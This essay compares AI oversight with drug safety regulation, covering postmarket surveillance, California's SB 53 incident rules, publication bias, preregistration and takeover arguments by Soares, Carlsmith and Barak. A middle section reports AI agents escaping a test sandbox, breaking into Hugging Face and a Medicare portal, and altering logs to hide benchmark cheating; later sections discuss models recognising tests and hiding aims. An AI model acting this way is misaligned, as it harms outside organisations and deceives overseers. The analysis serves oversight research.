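Spontaneous reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare. Doctors could connect thalidomide with malformed limbs because so few babies had been born with them before. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, and many of the older people who took it for arthritis would have had heart attacks anyway.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and in 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis showed that it was. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

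Merck settled the question with a trial meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared the drug with placebo in about 2,600 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or roughly one extra case for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

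In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies after approval. It also told the agency to build a system for searching the health records of millions of patients. Such active surveillance does not depend on a doctor becoming suspicious, and the records include how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports lack.

### How often new drugs run into trouble

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% had had at least one safety event. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) breaks down the 123 events into 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

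These figures count the FDA's actions, so they measure how often the agency learned something worrying, not how much harm the drugs did. A drug that nobody watched closely would not appear in them, even if it was harmful. Most of the affected drugs stayed on sale because they still helped enough people.

Safety events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms), drugs given accelerated approval, and drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline. Drugs whose reviews took less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others. The FDA may decide fastest when the evidence is clearest, so this doesn't show that quick reviews make drugs safer.

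### Watching a released model

The rule of three applies equally well to AI models. A developer that sees no serious failure in 10,000 realistic test conversations can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people then had one conversation each, as many as 150,000 could go seriously wrong. The limit would be even less reliable if the model distinguished tests from real use and behaved better in the tests.

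Once a model is on sale, its developer is in some ways better placed than a drug regulator, because it can count conversations and search them for signs of harm without waiting for complaints. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update had made the model flatter users. But the developer seldom learns what users did after they closed the chat, and it receives no records from people who download an open model and run it on their own computers. Slow harms are also a problem, because a model whose first serious harm took 4.2 years to appear would probably have been off the market for most of that time, and its successors might share the fault.

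### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

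| Incident | What must be true before a report is compulsory |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights | Death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
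| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it |

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the report to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

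The portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also accepts reports from the public, which makes it the nearest thing to a Yellow Card. The main difference is the threshold for reporting. A doctor can send in a Yellow Card on a suspicion, and analysts look for a pattern among thousands of them, whereas a report under SB 53 has to explain why the incident is critical. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether an incident involved deception or signals a greater danger. They add that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical incident.

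The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt, and ten for a death. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a prototype that the developer never releases.

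### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two outside organisations. OpenAI was using the agents internally in both cases, so monitoring that began only at release would have missed the breaches.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July to cheat on a test. OpenAI had asked them to exploit software flaws in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online through a flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and got in using login credentials that people had accidentally left public, along with flaws in the company's systems.

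The Medicare agent had the more ordinary task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read some internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

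| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Did the victim detect it unaided? | Yes, within days | No |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| From breach to OpenAI's discovery | 7–9 days | Up to 54 days |
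| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |

OpenAI discovered the first breach partly because Hugging Face had already found it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the ones its intruder had taken. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

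There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After another alarm on 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the package software, and they shut it down and closed the holes they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. As with the heart attacks in the first large Vioxx trial, people saw the signal but did not recognise how serious it was.

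The Medicare breach took much longer to discover because nobody in Australia had noticed it. OpenAI found it only when reviewing billions of past training and test runs. The company then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody read the message for about 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

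Neither case directly shows how a public product would behave. When OpenAI later gave a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in the same kind of test, its tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and it is weak evidence about agents that work inside the company without those protections.

### Did the law apply?

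A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so only the law's category for deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their methods.

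Evidence on that point came later in August, in OpenAI's technical report. It describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that the grader would not realise they had cheated. This makes the case for deception stronger than it was at the hearing, though a lawyer would still have to show that the incident materially raised catastrophic risk. The state had judged whether the incident was reportable before it had the details, which supports Arnold and Llerena's objection.

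Outside investigators left some questions unanswered. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to records from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local notes that the two groups agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded.

### Denominators, definitions and a duty to look

Public databases record many more incidents than SB 53 covers, but they depend heavily on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collect news stories about incidents such as deepfake scams, robotaxi crashes and harmful chatbot advice. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could mean that systems became more dangerous, that people used the same systems more or that journalists took more interest. Without a denominator, such as the number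 of conversations or miles driven, nobody can tell which. Developers have some of these numbers but do not have to publish them alongside the incidents.

The databases also differ in what they count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather news articles, and its totals are much higher. One analyst might count the Hugging Face breach as a single incident, while another might count each agent or compromised account separately. In medicine, companies and regulators code suspected reactions with a shared dictionary, so reports of a heart attack in Osaka and in Leeds fall under the same term.

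The incidents that became public after July 2026 show how much the number of known incidents depends on whether anyone looks for them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions that Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models into three outside organisations. The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but became public two months after it. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase, but part of that increase came from companies searching old records.

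SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the law had covered the Medicare breach and the 15 days had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. The law would not have shortened the eight weeks in which the breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's records. The report would also go to the state and need not reach the victim.

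OpenAI now supports an amendment that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, such as a model breaking through another organisation's security. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation that include continuing oversight of developers. Without a duty to look for incidents, a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report and would appear safer than one that searched.

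## Which results never get reported?

A developer that searches for faults in a model can still make it look safer than it is by publishing only the favourable results. Drug companies have often done the same with trials. The resulting distortion, called publication bias, can make a useless treatment look effective even if every published trial is honest and well run.

Suppose researchers test a useless alignment method, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look effective by luck. The chance that n independent tests all correctly show no effect is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

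| Number of tests | Chance of at least one apparent success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If researchers test a method 20 times and report only a success, readers will think they are seeing a single test with a small risk of error. The same happens if 20 teams each test the method once and only a team with a good result writes a paper. A systematic review cannot correct this, because it can only combine reported results.

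Selection also exaggerates the effects of treatments that work. Suppose a method really cuts a model's failure rate by 5 percentage points, but the results of small trials vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers publish only the trials that show a cut of at least 10 points, the published cuts will average about 13 points.

### Antidepressants

To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of all the trials, including the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for the drugs it approves, because companies must send it the results of all their phase 2 and phase 3 trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the articles in medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did the same for 30 trials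 of four newer drugs. They measured each drug's effect as the difference between drug and placebo, in standard deviations:

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect according to the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies never published the results of 23 of the 74 older trials, according to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*. Articles about another 11 presented the results as successes, though the FDA considered them unfavourable. A doctor who read every article would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded, when about half had. The older drugs did beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

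For the newer drugs, companies left six unfavourable trials unpublished and reported two others only in a combined article. Neither of those two trials had shown a clear benefit. The article pooled them and changed the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, which made the result statistically significant. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have made it significant.

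Reporting seems to have improved, though the evidence covers only four newer drugs. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, journal articles did not exaggerate these drugs' effect. The researchers give much of the credit to new registration rules, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to improve reporting.

### Registering a trial before it starts

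To register a trial, researchers publish a description of it, including its main outcome, before they know the results. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Few researchers used it fully until a group of leading medical journals announced that, from 2005, they would publish only trials that had been registered before enrolling anyone. Registrations rose by 73% in five months that year. In 2007, a US law made registration compulsory for many trials. As *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains, researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of completing the trial.

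*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, nearly half, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. Without registration, the investigators might have presented those trials as successes.

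Around 2000, heart patients' usual care also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that tougher comparisons explain the drop, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo. But they do not claim that registration caused it.

The choice of outcomes changed too. In Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials, 10 of the 17 early successes were on surrogates such as blood pressure or artery width, while most of the later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. This cannot explain the whole drop in successes, because even among trials that counted deaths or events, the share that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but it is not possible to tell how much from these trials.

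### Switched outcomes

Registration only helps if somebody compares the published article with the original plan. Researchers may plan to measure deaths, find no difference, and write up an improvement in blood pressure as though it had been their main interest. This is called outcome switching.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

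The count of 58 includes trials with any undisclosed change, however minor, so it does not mean that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. Researchers may also have good reasons to change an outcome. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, allows this as long as they disclose and explain the change. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT.

The 2025 edition of the CONSORT checklist has 30 items, some of them in a new section on open science. Researchers who follow that section say where readers can find the trial's registration, full protocol and statistical plan, and whether they will share the data. This should make outcome switching easier to catch, but a journal that endorses the checklist and then ignores it faces no penalty.

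### Who obeys the law?

In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford looked at 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the 2007 law. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. By the FDA's count in 2026, 29.6% of the trials that the law probably covers had no results on the register, compared with 36% in DeVito's study. That is a modest improvement, if the two counts are comparable.

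The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to report trial results, but the FDA has never collected one, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* reports 232 preliminary warnings in 13 years and only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports two more notices in October.

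Even a poorly enforced law seems to make a difference. *Seamless trials in oncology* found that researchers had posted results for 55% of cancer trials that combined phases 1 and 2, but for only 17% of phase 1 trials, which the law exempts. Other differences between the trials may explain some of this gap. Another problem is that the law doesn't cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* points out.

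### What goes into a system card

If the AI model is compared to a patient, the results missing in alignment are likely to be mainly from methods that researchers tried and found useless. If the model is compared to a drug, the missing results are likely to be unfavourable tests of a model that the public uses.

Machine learning researchers have a poor record of publishing failed methods. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. 93% of the papers claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims came from comparisons with a weak competitor. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse. This bias would be harder to measure among alignment methods than it was for Turner to measure among antidepressants, because no agency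 keeps a list of failed alignment methods.

Tests of released models appear mostly in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with a model. The developer chooses which checkpoints, prompts and tests to include. Five checkpoints and four versions of the system prompt make 20 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 64%. The real chance would be lower because related models tend to pass and fail together, but readers cannot allow for luck unless they know how many combinations the developer tried.

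Unlike a drug company, which hopes its trial will find an effect, a developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and an insensitive test can easily produce that result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, so it seemed no more capable. The test's makers later used a harder version, in which the model has to pick all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

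OpenAI stated which format it had used, and the makers had not yet published their recommendation to use the harder one, so the company was not hiding anything. But a developer that had run both formats could have reported only the reassuring result.

### Twenty-seven versions of Llama

The clearest evidence of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta privately tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

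To find out how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a company has good reason to release the version people prefer. But the winner's score will still tend to be too high.

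Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and Arena's organisers have disputed some of the findings. The paper's simulations are also inconsistent, with testing 10 versions adding about 100 points in one place and testing 20 adding about 50 in another. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on those simulations. Arena measures what people like, not whether a model is safe, but a developer could report safety tests selectively in the same way. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

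### A reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist, like CONSORT, for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details including which version of the model the developer tested, whether safeguards were on, how many times the developer ran the test and how well human experts did. They also cover what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer decided this before testing.

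Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or said what would have changed its conclusion.

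These reports came out before STREAM did, so their scores are a baseline. Someone would have to score reports from 2026 to find out whether the standard has changed what developers disclose. The scored reports also come from relatively open companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

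A thorough report can still describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for tracking how fully developers document their tests, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of good testing. Independent audits would help, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack them.

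### Preregistration in machine learning

Researchers outside medicine usually use the term "preregistration" for registering a study in advance. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever it finds. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas, so publication bias may not account for the whole difference.

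*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their final procedure and a rule for choosing future models. They ran the main test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after that date, and labelled the results from five later models exploratory.

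The researchers fixed the procedure before the new model's release, so they could not have adjusted it to suit that model. This safeguard would work less well for a developer, which can test its own models long before release. The developer would have to register its plan before training the next model.

A registered plan can also change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of how models are ranked, discloses 147 amendments. Disclosing them is better than not, but a reader has to check many changes to decide whether the final analysis was still the planned one.

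### What cannot be registered or published

Researchers often discover faults by accident, and they cannot register a study of something they did not expect, such as emergent misalignment. They do not need to register such work if they describe it as exploratory and run a registered test before relying on the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences ask researchers how many configurations they tried and present unregistered results as preliminary.

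Developers also make some decisions by weighing many kinds of evidence, which is hard to reduce to a rule beforehand. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that a developer publish examples of results that would make it more worried, without promising to act on them automatically. The commitment is weak, but readers would at least notice if the developer got one of those results and was not worried.

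Quick, private testing is a more serious difficulty. Unlike a drug company with a large trial, a developer can run a benchmark alone in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register the test as if it had not happened yet. An outside evaluator could prevent this by withholding the questions until the developer has registered the test and handed over the model.

A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could be useful to an attacker, and published test questions can end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. These risks are a good reason to withhold a method or a set of questions, but they seldom justify hiding the fact that a test took place. Even the US government's classified test of cyberattack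 ability could have a public entry listing the models tested.

### A register of alignment evaluations

A register could cover trials of alignment methods as well as safety tests of models that a developer plans to release. Each entry might look like this:

| What the developer records | When | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the main outcome | Before testing | Switched outcomes |
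| The checkpoint, or a rule for choosing it | Before testing | Picking the luckiest version |
| Prompts, tools and active safeguards | Before testing | A test too weak to find the fault |
| The number of training runs and repeats | Before testing | Stopping when the result looks good |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Before testing | Explaining away bad news |
| Every change to the plan, with a date and reason | As it happens | Undisclosed changes |
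| All results, including those for unreleased versions | By a fixed deadline | Unpublished failures |
| Who holds any hazardous details | With the results | Using danger as an excuse for secrecy |

Developers run thousands of small tests while building a model, and registering all of them would make the important ones hard to find. The duty to register could apply only to tests that a developer intends to cite as evidence that a method works or that a model is safe. A developer could still publish the results of unregistered tests if it labelled them as exploratory.

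The register would also need staff to compare entries with system cards, as Goldacre and colleagues compared plans with articles, and to publicly name developers whose results are overdue. Medical journals could require registration because researchers needed to publish in them. Developers publish their own system cards, so the pressure to register would have to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, large customers, or outside evaluators who refuse to test a model until the developer has registered the test.

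## Where does the comparison break down?

AI developers face less outside pressure than medical researchers to publish their results. Other differences concern the models themselves, and many of these weaken only one version of the comparison.

### Copying, restoring and redesigning

A developer can copy a model, restore an earlier version, read every weight and redesign the whole system, none of which a doctor can do to a patient. This makes working on a model more like engineering. It hardly affects the comparison between models and drugs, because manufacturers also make identical copies of a drug, withdraw it and redesign the molecule.

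Redesign is probably the most important of these powers. A developer that cannot train a fault out of one model can change the architecture of the next, or rewrite its pretraining text so that it learns values along with general knowledge. But a redesigned model is in effect a new patient, so results from the old one may not apply.

AI developers cannot always count on being able to restore an earlier version of a model. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on the risks of AI far more capable than people, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent it new battery software, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A developer could also lose the ability to fix a model, for example if the model disabled the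 monitoring that would have revealed a fault, or copied itself to computers outside the company.

Withdrawing one model also leaves similar models from other developers available. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If a dangerous ability comes with general capability, withdrawing a model may delay public access to that ability by only a few months.

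### No healthy state to restore

A doctor treating diabetes knows roughly what a patient's blood sugar should be, because healthy bodies keep it within a narrow range. A language model has no healthy state to return to. Before post-training it was not an assistant, and restoring an earlier checkpoint brings back whatever faults that version had. Developers have to choose what counts as good behaviour, and people disagree about it.

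Jeong's scans of three models differed so much that any of them could have looked abnormal beside another. This weakens the comparison between a model and a patient, particularly for diagnosis.

Doctors, like AI developers, choose some of their targets. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The new definition alone raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32% to 46%. Researchers can still test blood pressure drugs, because a trial needs only an agreed outcome. Similarly, a developer can test whether training reduces flattery without first describing a perfectly aligned model.

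### A new patient every few weeks

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had the highest score on the group's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. No later model has led for as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change 78 times in the ten and a half years that a successful drug spends in trials and review.

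That figure exaggerates how quickly AI models change. Epoch counts any rise in the score, including some within the margin of error, and a new top-scoring model may be an old one with further training. Even so, the pace is a problem for both versions of the comparison. Evidence that an alignment method works may be out of date before anyone publishes it, and a regulator may finish reviewing a model after most of its users have moved on.

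Flu vaccines suggest a partial solution. Manufacturers update them most years because the virus keeps changing. The FDA does not require a new trial of whether each version prevents illness, and relies instead on long experience with the same manufacturing process. A regulator could similarly examine a developer's training and testing process in depth, then check each new model more briefly. But a familiar process can still give uneven results. In American studies, flu vaccines have reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by about 10% to 60%, depending on the year. A new model may also have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

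### Many uses, and tests the model may recognise

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it. The drug was still dangerous to unborn babies, but for these patients the benefit justified the risk. A drug's safety therefore depends on its indication, the condition it is meant to treat.

A drug is approved to treat specific conditions, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may write limericks for one person and advise another who is suicidal, so one verdict on its safety would not mean much. This mainly weakens the comparison with drugs. About one in five American prescriptions is for an unapproved use, but a doctor considers each case, while a chatbot's user usually decides alone how to use it. Developers can partly make up for this by testing the most common and most dangerous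 uses separately.

A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Patients can seldom improve their results this way, though some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. Doctors can send these patients home with a cuff that takes readings for 24 hours, and developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use.

Monitoring should reveal many common faults, but it is a poor guide to what a model would do with far more power than it has now. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with misbehaving, a problem doctors don't face when they measure blood pressure.

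### The first critical try

In *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, illustrates this problem with a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. The country might first make him mock dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

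Soares expects that AI will eventually be able to do scientific research on its own, and to use that ability to overpower humanity. It would then have options it never had in training. Researchers could try to read its internal states, or simulate an opportunity to take over. But they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether it would react to the simulation as it would to a real opportunity. The first full test of that theory would come when the AI could actually take over, and if the theory was wrong, there might be nobody left to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, similarly argues in *AGI Ruin* that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal.

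Good theories can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics made superb predictions but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Soares describes two other obstacles. The first is that research on controlling AI will probably also make it more capable, and the gains in capability may come first. Medicine seldom has this problem, since a better understanding of diabetes does not make diabetes more dangerous. The second is that officials will be unable to tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature science of AI. Doctors used trials to identify fake treatments before they understood the body. But a trial requires letting some bad outcomes happen and having people survive to count them, which a severe enough AI failure might not allow.

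The argument also assumes that a powerful AI will probably have aims its developers did not intend. Soares compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for ice cream. If training shapes aims more reliably than evolution did, the first critical try may succeed.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, points out that having only one chance is not alarming by itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. People also sometimes do difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. A core part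 of Carlsmith's worry is that AI developers may be unable to find such conditions for practice.

He also distinguishes four situations in which AI could overpower humanity:

| Situation | What would lead to disaster | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems could take over together | They coordinate and try | Keep them from coordinating, and rely less on AI to restrain AI |
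| Several systems could disempower people within a short time, without coordinating | They all seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Very hard to prevent |
| Several systems could do so over a longer period, without coordinating | They seek power one after another | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over. But they may need other powerful systems to restrain any one system, and those systems might coordinate with it instead.

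### Many generations of Bobs

The usual reply to Soares is that developers will release AI gradually and learn from smaller failures. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that changed the world. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

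Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, defends a similar view in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In the discussion below it, he writes that there will be many generations of Bobs. An early one might do an intern's work, and later ones might run a town and then a province. For the danger to stay hidden, every generation would have to conceal its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow in size. He accepts that people might explain these failures away, in which case they would have had "many shots and missed them all".

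Barak's argument is strongest if each generation of models offers an independent chance to discover a hidden fault. If the fault had a 30% chance of becoming visible in each generation, it would stay hidden through ten generations only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But developers train successive models in similar ways, so whatever hides the fault in one generation may also hide it in the next.

In one commenter's scenario, models below some level of ability are too clumsy to hide bad aims, while models above it hide them reliably, well before they are able to take over. Researchers could then study bad aims only in the clumsy models, much as doctors might study an infection only in people with symptoms. Another commenter objects that even if progress is gradual, the failures people can learn from must still be followed at some point by one that kills the observer.

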